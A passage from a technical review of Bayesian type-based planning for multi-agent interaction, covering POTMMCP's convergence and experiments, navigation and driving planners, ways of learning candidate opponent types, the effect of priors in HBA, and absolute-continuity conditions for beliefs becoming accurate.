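The meta-policy chooses each suggestion as if the type were known, so the guide has much the same weakness as QMDP and gives no special weight to actions that would test a partner. The equal share $\lambda$ keeps such actions under consideration, but the search still has to find their value. The estimate at a new node has a similar limitation, because the program draws a policy suited to the sampled type and uses the return predicted by that policy's neural network instead of simulating the rest of the episode. POTMMCP therefore properly accounts for the value of information only if the agent can both receive it and act on it within the depth of the tree.

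### What the convergence theorem promises

Schwartz and colleagues prove that, as the number of simulations grows, the value POTMMCP computes for the current history converges in probability to within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the Bayes-optimal value. The theorem has these conditions:

- The other agents follow a joint policy from the list, drawn from a known prior, and their policies do not change.
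- States, actions and observations are finite in number, and rewards are bounded.
- The constant $c$ is large enough. The suggested value is above $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward.
- The search gives every action positive probability, which any $\lambda$ above zero ensures.
- The search stops looking ahead at the depth where $\gamma^{\text{depth}}$ falls below a chosen precision $\varepsilon$.

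The proof relies on the reduction to a POMDP. Simulations that draw the state, histories and type from the belief produce each possible future with the same probability as that POMDP, so an existing proof for single-agent tree search applies here too.

The limit is over the number of simulations run before a single move, not the number of rounds played. With unlimited computation, the agent would play Bayes-optimally from its first move, while still unsure whom it was facing, where "optimal" again means best on average under the prior. The proof also assumes that samples are drawn from the exact belief. If a program approximates that belief with a few hundred particles, running more simulations only improves its answer for those particles.

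With the experiments' settings, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the theorem's tolerance is 1, as large as the full reward for reaching the destination in the driving game. This did no harm in practice, because the cut-off is 459 steps ahead and every episode ended within 100 steps.

The stated rate of convergence is harder to accept. Schwartz and colleagues borrow the analysis of a related selection rule and give the bias as proportional to $\log N/N$ after $N$ simulations. But under the PUCT formula above, visits to an inferior action grow roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, so the error from those visits should still go to zero, but more like $1/\sqrt{N}$.

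Convergence can also take impossibly long. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) studies a chain of choices between stopping and continuing. In a chain of 20 steps, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, each later stop earns 0.05 less, and continuing to the very end earns 1. Exhaustive search of a tree that deep would check about a million endings. For PUCT with equal search priors and a typical constant, the paper's general formula gives at least $2^{256}$ simulations (about $10^{77}$) before the search first reaches the end.

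UCT has a worse form of the same problem. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2014) points out that its bonus comes from a formula for independent samples from one fixed distribution, whereas the returns at a node shift as the search changes its choices further down. The chain is an extreme case, and a planner that stops immediately loses only 0.05. Still, the example shows that a designer needs experiments, not the theorem, to determine whether 20 seconds of search is enough.

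### Tests in three grid worlds

Schwartz and colleagues tested POTMMCP in three kinds of grid world. In the driving game, vehicles try to reach their destinations without crashing, and each sees only its surroundings. In pursuit-evasion, an evader tries to reach a safe place before a pursuer sees it, and each player receives six bits of information per step. In predator-prey, teammates must work together to surround their prey. The four-predator version, which needs three predators for each capture, has about 6 × 10¹⁴ states.

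Each candidate set contained four or five neural-network policies trained by reinforcement learning. For driving and pursuit-evasion, the lowest-level policy trained against a random player, and each higher one trained against the policy one level below. The other agents used the bottom four levels. The planning agent could also use the fifth, so it always had a policy trained to beat the one it faced. For predator-prey, five teams trained separately and developed different behaviours. In the main experiments, the candidate set included every policy the other agents used, and the prior was uniform over those policies.

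The planners had between 0.1 and 20 seconds for each move. The comparison included:

- an adapted version of the previous leading planner, I-POMCP-PF, which used the same belief updates but chose actions without a search prior, estimating values at new nodes either by random play or from the meta-policy;
- an agent that picked one policy from the meta-policy at the start and kept to it, with no belief and no search;
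- an agent that knew the other agents' policy and used the best reply from the list.

POTMMCP earned more reward than both versions of I-POMCP-PF in every environment at equal planning time. In two environments, given enough time, it matched the agent that knew the true policy. At 20 seconds, it searched about 13 steps deep, compared with about 5 for I-POMCP-PF. Depth mattered most for the evader, whose early choice of route affects its chances of being seen much later.

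I-POMCP-PF performed worse with the meta-policy's value estimates than with random play. Rewards in these games are sparse, so the estimated values of two actions often differ by only a factor of $\gamma$, or 1%. Random variation between simulations hides a difference that small. POTMMCP's search prior favours the better action from the start, but it would slow the search if it favoured bad actions.

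The choice of temperature mattered less. The softmax setting had the highest average score, but its lead over always choosing the best entry or choosing evenly was not significant. Using the right single policy as the guide worked about as well as using the meta-policy, but using the wrong one often worked much worse. Schwartz and colleagues saw no obvious way to tell beforehand which policy was right.

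With 15 candidate policies in driving and pursuit-evasion, POTMMCP still clearly outperformed the agent without belief or search, and it kept improving with more planning time. Adding candidate policies does not increase the computation per simulation, because each simulation uses only one joint type, but the belief may need more particles.

These results are good evidence that guided search beats unguided search when the list includes the other agents' policies, but weaker evidence for planning with beliefs in general. I-POMCP-PF updated the same beliefs as POTMMCP, so comparing the two measures only the effect of the guide. The agent without search also had no beliefs, so comparing it with POTMMCP cannot separate the effect of beliefs from that of search. Schwartz and colleagues did not test an obvious alternative that needs less computation, an agent that updates its belief and follows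 whichever listed policy has the highest expected payoff in the table. When they drew the other agents from outside the list, trained the same way from different random seeds, POTMMCP's returns fell significantly but stayed above I-POMCP-PF's.

### From two agents to fifty

Zhu and Lin compared a much wider range of planners, on problems with up to 4.6 × 10¹⁴⁵ states. Their framework, mentioned earlier, looks ahead $n$ levels while updating the belief, then $m$ levels with the belief frozen, and then applies a rough estimate of the remaining value. It gives the exact solution when $n$ is infinite, a frozen-belief planner when $n$ is zero and $m$ is infinite, and QMDP when both are zero and the estimate uses QMDP's values. Zhu and Lin predict that, for a given estimate, a planner that searches deeper and more carefully will do better.

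The experiments tested 13 planners on maps where every agent has to reach its own goal without colliding. The planning agent assumes that each other agent is taking a shortest path to some empty square. It therefore has one type per empty square, which gives 30 types on the smallest map and 818 on the largest. The score is the number of steps to the goal, and a collision counts as the longest route allowed, which is 144 steps with 20 agents and 256 with 50.

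There were three groups of opponents. The first mostly headed for their own goals, but might sometimes move at random or avoid other agents. The second were malicious and sometimes chased the planning agent. The third was self-play, in which every agent used the same planner.

The searches in the table below use a fast route planner to estimate the value of each new node. The program draws goals for the other agents from the belief, computes collision-free routes for all agents, and bases the estimate on the length of the planning agent's route. Full-width search considers all of the planning agent's moves to a depth of one or two steps.

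Two of the planners hardly plan at all. A "safe agent" rules out any move that could lead to a collision on the next step, whatever the others do. Of the remaining moves, it takes the one that leaves the shortest path to its goal, ignoring everyone else. It can wait for ever behind an agent that has parked in its way. An "enhanced" safe agent treats a neighbour that has stayed still for long enough as an obstacle and goes round it. Lower scores are better:

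| Agents on the map | Opponents | Safe | Enhanced safe | Full-width search | Tree search with PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (8 × 8) | Goal-directed | 7.33 | 4.95 | 4.74 | 5.47 |
| 2 (8 × 8) | Malicious | 5.18 | 5.18 | 5.32 | 6.93 |
| 4 | Goal-directed | 13.53 | 8.44 | 8.26 | 11.71 |
| 4 | Malicious | 11.43 | 11.76 | 13.65 | 18.54 |
| 20 | Goal-directed | 73.92 | 35.52 | too slow | 56.04 |
| 20 | Malicious | 40.26 | 40.62 | too slow | 64.02 |
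| 50 | Goal-directed | 111.80 | 74.60 | too slow | 119.26 |
| 50 | Malicious | 79.42 | 79.84 | too slow | 132.87 |

On small maps, the careful planners do only slightly better than the enhanced safe agent. With four agents and goal-directed opponents, full-width search leads by 0.18 steps, less than one standard error of the difference over 1,500 runs. The search took about 37 seconds, while a safe agent took less than two thousandths of a second. Careful planning did have a clear advantage in two-agent self-play, where the frozen-belief planner that re-solved its problem after every move averaged 4.96 steps and the enhanced safe agent averaged 5.98.

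On crowded maps, the tree search had too little computation to test the prediction that careful planning wins. With 20 agents, it ran only 80 simulations, or 16 for each of its five possible first moves, in a game with about 10¹⁴ joint actions per step. This took around 32 seconds, while a safe agent needed 0.005 seconds. The result shows that caution is a good choice when computation is limited, but not how well a belief planner would perform with ample computation.

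The scoring also favours caution. With 20 agents, the shortest path averages about 11 steps and a collision counts as 144, so an agent can wait many steps to avoid one collision and still score better. Unlike a safe agent, the planning agent relies on a belief about its opponents, and that belief was wrong against malicious ones because no type on the list chases anyone. The planning agent assumed that others would leave their shortest paths less than once in a thousand moves, so a chase would have quickly shifted its belief towards squares that the opponent was not trying to reach.

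Even so, caution alone was not enough. With 20 agents and goal-directed opponents, recognising parked agents more than halved the score, from 73.92 to 35.52. Judging that an agent has parked is itself a very simple belief about it, and it can be wrong. In self-play with 50 agents, the ordinary safe agents averaged 77 steps and those that also recognised parked agents averaged 209, probably because agents that were waiting for each other began to treat one another as permanent obstacles.

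### Drivers who react

In Zhu and Lin's game, a vehicle can stop instantly on any step, and most opponents take little account of it. In real traffic, a car needs time to brake, and another driver may yield if the car moves first. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore distinguishes passive planners, which prepare for predicted behaviour, from active ones, which model how other drivers will respond to the planner's own decisions.

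Designers often choose the passive kind for speed. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) presents a real-time planner that takes its belief about other vehicles' future paths from a prediction network and chooses among nine manoeuvres over an eight-second horizon. Although the QMDP approximation ignores the value of gathering information, the planner uses it because a processor can then run parts of the calculation in parallel.

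*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents an active planner that assumes each nearby driver is one of two types. When the planning car moves up alongside, a cautious driver slows to open a gap and an aggressive one speeds up to close it. The planner builds a tree of possible reactions, updates its belief about the drivers' types at each node, and weights the branches by their probability. Because it can plan different actions for different reactions, it can account for the benefit of learning a driver's type.

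In a simulated motorway merge, the car accelerated briefly after 0.8 seconds, although this took it away from its preferred speed. The other driver yielded, the car's belief about the driver's type settled on "cautious", and the car merged ahead. In a roundabout, the car probed the other driver in the same way before its exit, and drove another lap if the driver refused to yield. Zhu and colleagues did not add a reward for gathering information. As in the tit-for-tat test, the car probed because its planning accounted for how its beliefs would change.

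The tree samples only a few of the other drivers' possible reactions. On a three-lane motorway with up to five other drivers in the calculation, it covers 1.6 seconds and contains 31 nodes. That works out at two sampled reactions per node for the first two steps and one per node after that, while five drivers of two types make 32 joint types. The full problem still took between 0.4 and 3 seconds to solve. A neural network that makes the easy decisions in advance cut this to between 0.3 and 0.65 seconds in most cases, but the car has to choose a new action every 0.2 seconds, so the planner does not yet run in real time.

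Probing occurs in those simulations, and an earlier experiment measured how much it helps. In *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving*, Qi, Aori and colleagues (2025) ran several controllers through 600 simulated merges each, half with a cautious driver and half with an aggressive one. Their "driving cost" adds up departures from the desired speed and the effort of accelerating and braking.

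| Controller | Merged ahead | Time to finish | Driving cost | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares for the worst case | 1.0% | 5.85 s | 579 | 0.05 s |
| Several futures, no reactions | 4.6% | 5.22 s | 315 | 0.32 s |
| Several futures with reactions | 24.6% | 4.93 s | 110 | 0.43 s |
| Reactions and belief updates | 43.0% | 4.65 s | 69 | 1.15 s |

None of the controllers had a collision, so worst-case planning had no detectable safety benefit in this test, although the worst-case controller kept the greatest distance. It almost never merged ahead because it assumed the other driver would do whatever was most harmful. Belief planning saved 1.2 seconds per merge and greatly reduced braking.

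Planning for several futures instead of only the worst one lowered the cost by 264. Modelling the driver's reactions, which needs types but no belief update, lowered it by another 205. Adding belief updates cut the remaining cost by 37% and nearly doubled how often the car merged ahead. Qi and colleagues also tried a controller with an explicit bonus for gathering information. It merged ahead slightly more often (47.3%) but had a higher cost (81) because it sometimes probed unnecessarily.

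Caution did well in Zhu and Lin's experiments and badly in those of Qi and colleagues, partly because the two studies measured and assumed different things. Zhu and Lin penalised collisions heavily and tested the planners against opponents that their types didn't describe. Qi and colleagues also scored smoothness and speed, and every simulated driver followed one of the two modelled types. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how the belief planner would perform with a driver who yields at first and then changes their mind.

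Qi and colleagues trained a neural network to choose among three of the controllers at each moment, preferring the simplest one that would do nearly as well as the best. The combination merged ahead in 44.8% of runs, at a driving cost of 72. Both results were close to the full belief planner's, and the average computing time was about a quarter as long. The combination used belief planning in only 1.4% of steps and worst-case planning in 56.3%. Its average computing time, 0.31 seconds, was still about six times the simulation's 0.05-second step.

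## Choosing the candidate policies and the prior

In the driving and route-planning experiments, the designers based the candidate types on their own assumptions about behaviour. Albrecht and colleagues mention that a program can also generate types from the description of the game or learn them from records of past play.

### Writing or generating the types

An expert on the task can write a type in a few lines of code. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, wrote four for a foraging game, in which agents with different skill levels collect items on a grid and need each other's help for some of them. Two types are leaders that choose an item on their own. The other two are followers that guess which item another agent would choose and go there too. Hand-written types can cover behaviour that nobody has recorded, but they leave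 out whatever the expert didn't think of. Yu, Su and Lu (2025), in *Planning with Quantized Opponent Models*, say that methods with manually defined types struggle to scale.

A generator needs only the rules and payoffs. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, used three generators for repeated games with two players and two actions each:

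- **Leader-follower-trigger agents** aim for a particular sequence of joint actions. If the other player deviates, a leader punishes it by holding its payoff as low as possible, and a follower jumps to a random point in the sequence and carries on. A trigger agent switches for good to the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff for itself.
- **Evolved decision trees** look at the other player's last three actions and choose a reply without randomising.
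- **Evolved neural networks** look at both players' last two actions and output a probability for each reply.

A genetic algorithm evolves the trees and networks in two pools, one for each player. It scores each candidate by its payoff against a random selection from the other pool, plus a bonus for differing from the rest of its own pool. Without that bonus, the trees tend to become nearly identical.

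These generators cover a narrower range of policies than they appear to. After the opening rounds, a decision tree depends on three past actions, which have eight possible combinations, so there are only 2⁸ = 256 different trees. None of them is grim trigger, because a tree cannot respond to a defection more than three rounds old. Each network amounts to 16 probabilities, one for each combination of four past actions, so no network can represent fictitious play, which counts the opponent's actions over all rounds. The algorithm also tends to discard rules that play like a careless person, because they earn little.

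### Learning the types

Reinforcement learning can produce candidate policies for games too complex for such small programs. Schwartz and colleagues got their candidates this way, but their planner's returns fell when the other agents had been trained by the same procedure from different random seeds. A few training runs therefore don't cover the other policies the same procedure can produce, let alone human behaviour.

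In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) object that most opponent models depend on domain-specific rules of thumb. Their method, GenBR, generates an opponent model through training and keeps updating it during play. When people played the bargaining game Deal-or-No-Deal with the resulting agents, total welfare was about the same as when people played each other. This is better evidence than a test against other trained agents, because the people's strategies did not come from the training procedure.

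A designer can also list goals instead of complete rules. In *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, Huang and colleagues (2024) present HOP, a system that learns a policy for each goal and updates its belief about other agents' goals both during and between episodes. The designer then has to guess only what others might want, but may still miss a goal. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) trained a network to predict where a rival is heading in a competitive foraging game. The predictions helped against an unfamiliar rival that was looking for food, but in well-trained agents the advantage vanished against a rival that was tracking the agent itself.

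*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a method for extracting types from recorded games between programs. An encoder network compresses each recording into a point in a low-dimensional space, and a decoder predicts the next few actions from that point and the current observation. The method then clusters the points and treats each cluster as a type. The decoder can also generate new agents of each type.

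Records show only what players did in the situations that arose. If every recorded player cooperated throughout, the data fit tit-for-tat and grim trigger equally well, and the network's prediction of what happens after a defection is a guess. A designer can reduce this problem by recording games in which someone deliberately tries unusual moves.

### Quantized Opponent Models

Quantized Opponent Models (QOM), a method Yu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, makes the grouping part of training instead of a separate step afterwards. Yu and colleagues assume that the space of opponent policies is huge but most opponents share a few behavioural types.

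QOM learns its types before play with a quantised autoencoder. An encoder network turns a recorded trajectory into a vector $z$. The program then replaces $z$ with one of $K$ stored vectors $e_1, \ldots, e_K$. In the usual design, it picks the nearest:

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert.$$

The decoder's only description of the opponent is the stored vector $e_k$, and it is trained to give high probability to the actions the opponent took. Training adjusts the networks and stored vectors together until each vector represents a group of opponents whose actions fit one set of predictions reasonably well. The $K$ vectors are then the candidate set, and the decoder supplies the likelihoods.

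During play, QOM updates its belief by Bayes' rule and smooths each update to avoid overconfidence. Smoothing matters more for learned types than for exact ones, because small errors in the decoder compound. If the decoder overstates one type's action probabilities by 5% relative to another's at every step, the odds between them are wrong by a factor of about 130 after 100 steps.

To choose actions, QOM computes a soft best response to each type, which favours the better actions without always taking the best one. It mixes these responses in proportion to its belief in each type. It also runs a tree search with the PUCT rule and updates the belief along each simulated future.

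Mixing the best responses to each type can lead to poor play. In the penalty game, an agent that is unsure whether its partner leans left or right, and mixes its best responses to the two equally, loses an average of 5 per round. It would lose nothing by playing middle, but the mixture never includes middle because it is not a best response to either type. A search that evaluates every action under the whole belief can find it. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* uses this kind of mixture as its policy, with one sub-policy for each of its four play styles.

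Yu and colleagues tested QOM against fixed, changing, and unseen opponents. They report better performance than existing methods with less computation for search. The tests with unseen opponents examine their premise most directly, because the belief is useful only if a new opponent resembles one of the $K$ types or a mixture of them.

If $K$ is too small, the catalogue merges opponents that the planner needs to tell apart. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose one stored vector has to represent a population of 20% unconditional cooperators and 80% tit-for-tat players. If the decoder uses only the previous round, its best prediction after a defection is that the opponent cooperates with probability 0.2. Under this model, testing the partner has no value because the response gives no lasting information about its type. The planner therefore cooperates and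 earns 30, while a planner with two separate types would test its partner and have an expected return of 33.08. A decoder that used the whole history could avoid this loss even with one vector, by learning the reduced form of the two types.

### Types with unknown parameters

Albrecht and Stone's method lies between a fixed list of policies and a continuum. Each of their four foraging types has three unknown numbers: the agent's skill level, how far it can see, and the width of its field of view. Their program stores one current estimate of these numbers for each type instead of listing many possible settings.

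After every observed action, the program selects some of the types, revises its estimates of their parameters, and then updates its belief in all four types. Albrecht and Stone compared three ways to revise an estimate. Gradient ascent shifts the parameters in the direction that makes the latest action more probable. Approximate Bayesian updating represents the distribution over each parameter as a polynomial and multiplies it by another polynomial fitted to the likelihood at five points. Global optimisation searches for the combination of parameters that best explains the whole history, trying ten combinations per update.

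Revising a type's parameters can also make its stored internal state wrong. For example, a forager with a wider view might have noticed a different item three steps ago and would now be walking towards it. The program therefore has to rebuild the internal state, if necessary by replaying the history with the new parameters. It also has to give every action a small positive probability, whatever the parameters are, so that a wrong estimate doesn't eliminate the right type.

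Albrecht and Stone ran 500 random tasks on a 10 × 10 grid with two agents, and 500 on a 15 × 15 grid with three. The candidate types always included the true one. An agent that also had the correct parameter values for that type completed 98% of the tasks on the small grid and 79% on the large one. With random parameter values that it never updated, it completed 71% and 41%. In many of these failures, wrong predictions left the agent stuck in a loop.

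Global optimisation gave the best completion rates, followed by Bayesian updating and then gradient ascent, but it took about 1 second per update, compared with 0.05 and 0.03 seconds for the other two. Revising the estimates for one type per step worked about as well as revising them for all four and took about a quarter of the time. Choosing which type to revise with probability proportional to the current belief in it usually worked less well than a rule that favoured types whose estimates had been changing most but still tried the others. This was because beliefs often settled early on one type, and the program then seldom corrected its estimates for the rest.

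Even the best of these methods often misidentified the type. By the end of a task, the agent with the right numbers gave the true type an average probability of 0.975, compared with 0.48 for global optimisation with ten combinations and 0.31 for random numbers. Every method ended with an average probability above 0.9 on the type it rated most likely, so the agent using global optimisation was confidently wrong in roughly half of its runs. The true type with the wrong numbers can predict worse than a false type, in which case the update lowers the true type's probability.

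The designer can also use a continuous prior instead of listing types. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* describes a model with a Dirichlet prior, a smooth distribution over all possible action probabilities, for each state of the game. The agent updates it by counting the opponent's actions in that state. This rules out no policy that depends only on the state, but the agent has to learn about every state separately. If the opponent also reacts to recent joint actions, the agent has many more situations to learn about. A continuous prior also gives zero probability to any exact parameter value. Albrecht and Stone show that this violates the condition required for the strongest results on accurate beliefs, though the estimates can still approach the true value.

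### How long the list should be

A longer list of candidate policies is more likely to contain one close to the true policy, but each addition helps less as the list grows. Suppose a partner plays left with an unknown fixed probability. With five evenly spaced candidates, one is always within 0.1 of the true value. With ten, one is always within 0.05, and with 100, within 0.005. If the policy has three such probabilities, reaching the same precision for each takes 125, 1,000 and a million candidates, respectively.

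More types also take more computation, which a planner could use to look further ahead. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020) raises the possibility that a fast, inaccurate opponent model leads to better play than an accurate but slow one. Its fastest model assumes that the opponent does nothing. This matters in commercial video games, where the opponent model shares the processor with graphics and sound, and a human player is waiting.

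A uniform prior over a longer list gives each type less weight. This usually delays learning only slightly, because the extra evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the number of types. Near-duplicates are a bigger problem. If a designer lists nine versions of an aggressive driver and one cautious driver, a uniform prior assigns probability 0.9 to the driver being aggressive, although the designer may only have wanted to describe aggression in more detail. The designer can avoid this by dividing the prior between the two families first, and then within each family.

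Types that behave alike take longer to tell apart. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability 0.9 in every round. The agent needs about 13 typical rounds to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true type over one that cooperates with probability 0.6. It needs about 82 rounds if the other type cooperates with probability 0.8, and about 275 if that probability is 0.85. But confusing the 0.9 and 0.85 types rarely matters, because their forecasts are nearly the same. The delay is harmful when types behave alike now but call for different actions, as tit-for-tat and grim trigger do.

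The right number of candidates therefore depends more on the decisions the agent faces than on the variety of possible partners. In the penalty game with a penalty of 20, against a partner who never plays middle, the agent should play left if the partner plays left more than two thirds of the time, right if the partner plays left less than one third of the time, and middle in between. Three candidates, which play left with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, are nearly enough. In the long run, the belief settles on the candidate that predicts the partner best. This leads to the wrong action only if the partner's true probability of playing left is between 0.667 and 0.683, or in the mirror-image band near one third, and the agent then loses less than half a point per round.

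### Testing whether the prior matters

AI researchers have commonly used uniform priors in their experiments. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy tested whether the choice of prior matters, given that a few observations can change a belief drastically. They ran Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA) in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. In these games, each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties, and the rank serves as the payoff. The set contains every such game that is not a relabelling of another. The players agree on the best outcome in 21 of the 78 games.

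In every play, HBA received the other player's true type and nine random types from the same generator. Its opponent was either a randomly generated type, a fictitious player, which replies to the frequencies of HBA's past actions, or a version of the fictitious player that keeps separate frequencies for each previous joint action. Plays against the random type lasted 100 rounds. Plays against the two fictitious players lasted 10,000 rounds and used only the 48 games where those players had no action that was best regardless of what HBA did.

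Albrecht and colleagues compared ten priors. The uniform prior was the baseline. A "random" prior gave a probability of 0.0001 to each of five types chosen by chance and divided the rest equally among the other five. Four "value" priors favoured types that promise good outcomes:

$$P(\theta) \propto \psi(\theta)^{10}.$$

Here $\psi(\theta)$ is an expected total over the opening rounds if the other player has type $\theta$ and HBA plays optimally against it. It is the total of HBA's own payoff in the Utility prior, the other player's payoff in the Stackelberg prior, the sum of the two in the Welfare prior, and their product in the Fairness prior. Raising $\psi(\theta)$ to the tenth power makes each prior strongly favour types with higher values. Under the Utility prior, for example, a type that gives HBA an expected total of 20 gets about 18 times as much prior probability as one that gives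 it 15.

The other four priors used the same measures but came from linear programming. For each pair of types, the program computes the loss from planning against one when the other is true. It then finds the probabilities that minimise the largest expected loss.

HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and usually in under 20. Even so, the choice of prior significantly affected long-run payoffs with all three type generators, against all three kinds of opponent, and in games with and without conflict.

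### Why early moves have lasting effects

Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors can lead to different opening moves. These influence how the other player behaves later, and by the time HBA knows the type, the game may already be on a worse course. One of the no-conflict games shows how this can happen. The planning agent's payoff comes first in each pair:

| Planning agent | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
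|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| B | 2, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose the partner is a fictitious player that starts with B and plays A only when the agent has played A in more than half of the previous rounds. If the agent opens with A, it earns 1 in the first round and 4 in every later one. Suppose instead that the agent's prior favours types that always play B, so it plays B for three rounds before learning the partner's type. To get the partner to play A, it must then play A four times while the partner still plays B, earning 8 points less than if it had stayed with B. After that, it earns 1 point more per round than it would with B, so switching is worthwhile only if the agent plans more than 12 rounds ahead.

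An agent with a shorter horizon stays at B and earns 3 per round for the rest of the game, even though it knows exactly how its partner works. Each further round of B adds three rounds to the horizon it would need to leave. After 100 rounds of B, it would have to look more than 303 rounds ahead. Over 10,000 rounds, the opening is worth almost 10,000 points.

Deep planning can reduce the effect of the prior because the agent can plan how to recover from a bad start. In the study, this happened with leader-follower-trigger types and a fictitious opponent in no-conflict games. But looking far enough ahead often takes too much computation for HBA.

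A moderate increase in planning depth can instead strengthen the prior's effect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the partner either always cooperates or plays grim trigger. An agent that considers only the current round defects whatever its prior is, since the two types differ only in later rounds. An agent that looks two rounds ahead expects 3 + 5 = 8 from cooperating now and defecting next. If $p$ is the probability of the unconditional cooperator, defecting now is worth 6 + 4$p$. The agent therefore cooperates if $p$ is below one half and defects if it is above, so with one extra round of planning, its opening move depends on the prior. Albrecht and colleagues saw the prior's effect grow with depth when HBA used neural-network types against a randomly generated opponent in games of conflict.

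If mistakes are irreversible, the prior can have permanent effects even on a perfect planner. For example, grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. If the prior leads the planner to defect once against it, no later planning can restore cooperation.

### Priors that are not judgements of probability

The value priors had consistent effects. The Utility prior tended to raise HBA's own payoffs, while the Stackelberg prior raised the other player's payoffs along with welfare and fairness. The Welfare and Fairness priors had effects similar to the Stackelberg prior's but less consistent. The linear-programming versions gave similar results. The random prior did not differ consistently from the uniform one, so concentrating probability on fewer types doesn't by itself explain the gains.

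The two types from the Prisoner's Dilemma show how such a pattern can arise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent can earn 50 against the unconditional cooperator and 30 against grim trigger. The Utility formula gives the cooperator a prior probability of 0.994, so the agent defects. The Stackelberg formula puts all the weight on grim trigger, because a cooperator that the agent exploits earns nothing, and the agent cooperates. The table gives the agent's return and then the partner's:

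| Prior | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays grim trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 50, 0 | 14, 9 |
| Stackelberg | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

Neither formula uses any evidence about which partner is more likely. Albrecht and colleagues compare the value priors to "optimism in uncertainty", a principle from reinforcement learning in which an agent acts as if the unknown were favourable until it learns otherwise. If the partner is one of the favoured types, the game goes as planned. If not, HBA soon learns the true type and adjusts. This defence assumes that the agent can still adjust after it learns the type, but against grim trigger it can't.

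A value prior can also be understood as a change of objective. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises a sum of returns weighted by the probability of each type, so multiplying a type's probability by 18 has the same effect as multiplying every return against that type by 18. An agent with the Utility prior may therefore treat all its types as equally likely but give more weight to returns against the profitable ones.

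Changing the objective in this way could not have raised an exact planner's average payoff when the opponent was a randomly generated type. That opponent came from the same generator as the other nine types, so the uniform prior matched the true odds and would already have given an exact planner the highest possible average. Any gain from the Utility prior in those plays must have come from compensating for HBA's limited planning depth. The study is therefore good evidence that priors matter for planners with short horizons, but it gives no reason to prefer a value prior if the agent can plan the whole interaction.

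Albrecht and colleagues suggest that automatic methods could set the prior, so that a designer would not have to specify it by hand. The designer would still have to choose what the prior favours and the scale of the payoffs. Adding 10 points to every payoff does not change any best response, but over five rounds it raises totals of 20 and 15 to 70 and 65. The ratio between the corresponding prior probabilities then falls from about 18 to about 2.

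The linear-programming priors have a different weakness, which Albrecht and colleagues acknowledge. The optimisation assumes that the agent draws one type at random from the prior and plans against it, whereas HBA plans against the whole belief. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, treating grim trigger as a cooperator loses 16, and treating a cooperator as grim trigger loses 20. The program balances these losses by giving the cooperator a probability of 5/9, which limits the expected loss to 8.9 under that assumption. But HBA defects with certainty whenever this probability exceeds 4/9, so it loses the full 16 against grim trigger.

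## When beliefs about the other agents become accurate

In the 78-game study, the partner's type was always on the planning agent's list of possible types, and the agent usually identified it. Game theorists have worked out when an agent's beliefs are bound to become accurate in this way, and a short calculation shows how wrong its forecasts can be before then.

Both results concern the probabilities of whole courses of play. Call any set of complete courses of play an event, for example "the partner cooperates in every round". Let $P^*(A)$ be the true probability of event $A$, given the policies that all the agents follow. Let $B(A)$ be the probability that the planning agent gives to $A$ before play starts:

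$$B(A) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(A \mid \theta).$$

### Grain of truth and absolute continuity

Let $\theta^*$ be the policy that the other agent actually follows, or the joint policy if there are several others. The belief has a grain of truth if $P(\theta^*) > 0$. True play is absolutely continuous with respect to the belief if, for every event $A$,

$$P^*(A) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(A) > 0.$$

A belief can satisfy absolute continuity without containing a grain of truth. In an example from Kalai and Lehrer, a player believes that its partner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma follows some trigger strategy, but the partner plays tit-for-tat. Suppose the player gives probability 0.3 to grim trigger and divides the rest among versions of it that also start defecting on a set date, even if unprovoked. The player gives tit-for-tat probability 0, so there is no grain of truth. But if the player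 always cooperates, both sides cooperate forever. That outcome has true probability 1 and the player gives it probability 0.3, so absolute continuity holds.

Absolute continuity would fail if the planning agent defected once and then went back to cooperating. Its tit-for-tat partner would forgive the defection, but every strategy on the list gives forgiveness probability zero. Absolute continuity can therefore depend on the planning agent's own policy, whereas a grain of truth depends only on the prior and the partner's strategy.

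In another of Kalai and Lehrer's examples, both conditions fail. The partner always plays left, but the planning agent is certain that the partner chooses by tossing a fair coin every round. The agent can always apply Bayes' rule, because its belief gives a run of $t$ lefts the positive probability $2^{-t}$. But "left forever" has true probability 1 and probability 0 under the belief, and the agent keeps predicting left with probability one half however many lefts it sees. The belief does have a weaker property, which covers only events that a finite history can determine. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* calls this property "local absolute continuity".

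A finite candidate set that contains the true policy meets both conditions if every type has a positive prior. Write $w$ for $P(\theta^*)$. The sum that defines $B(A)$ has no negative terms, and one of its terms is $w P^*(A)$, so

$$B(A) \ge w\,P^*(A) \quad \text{for every event } A.$$

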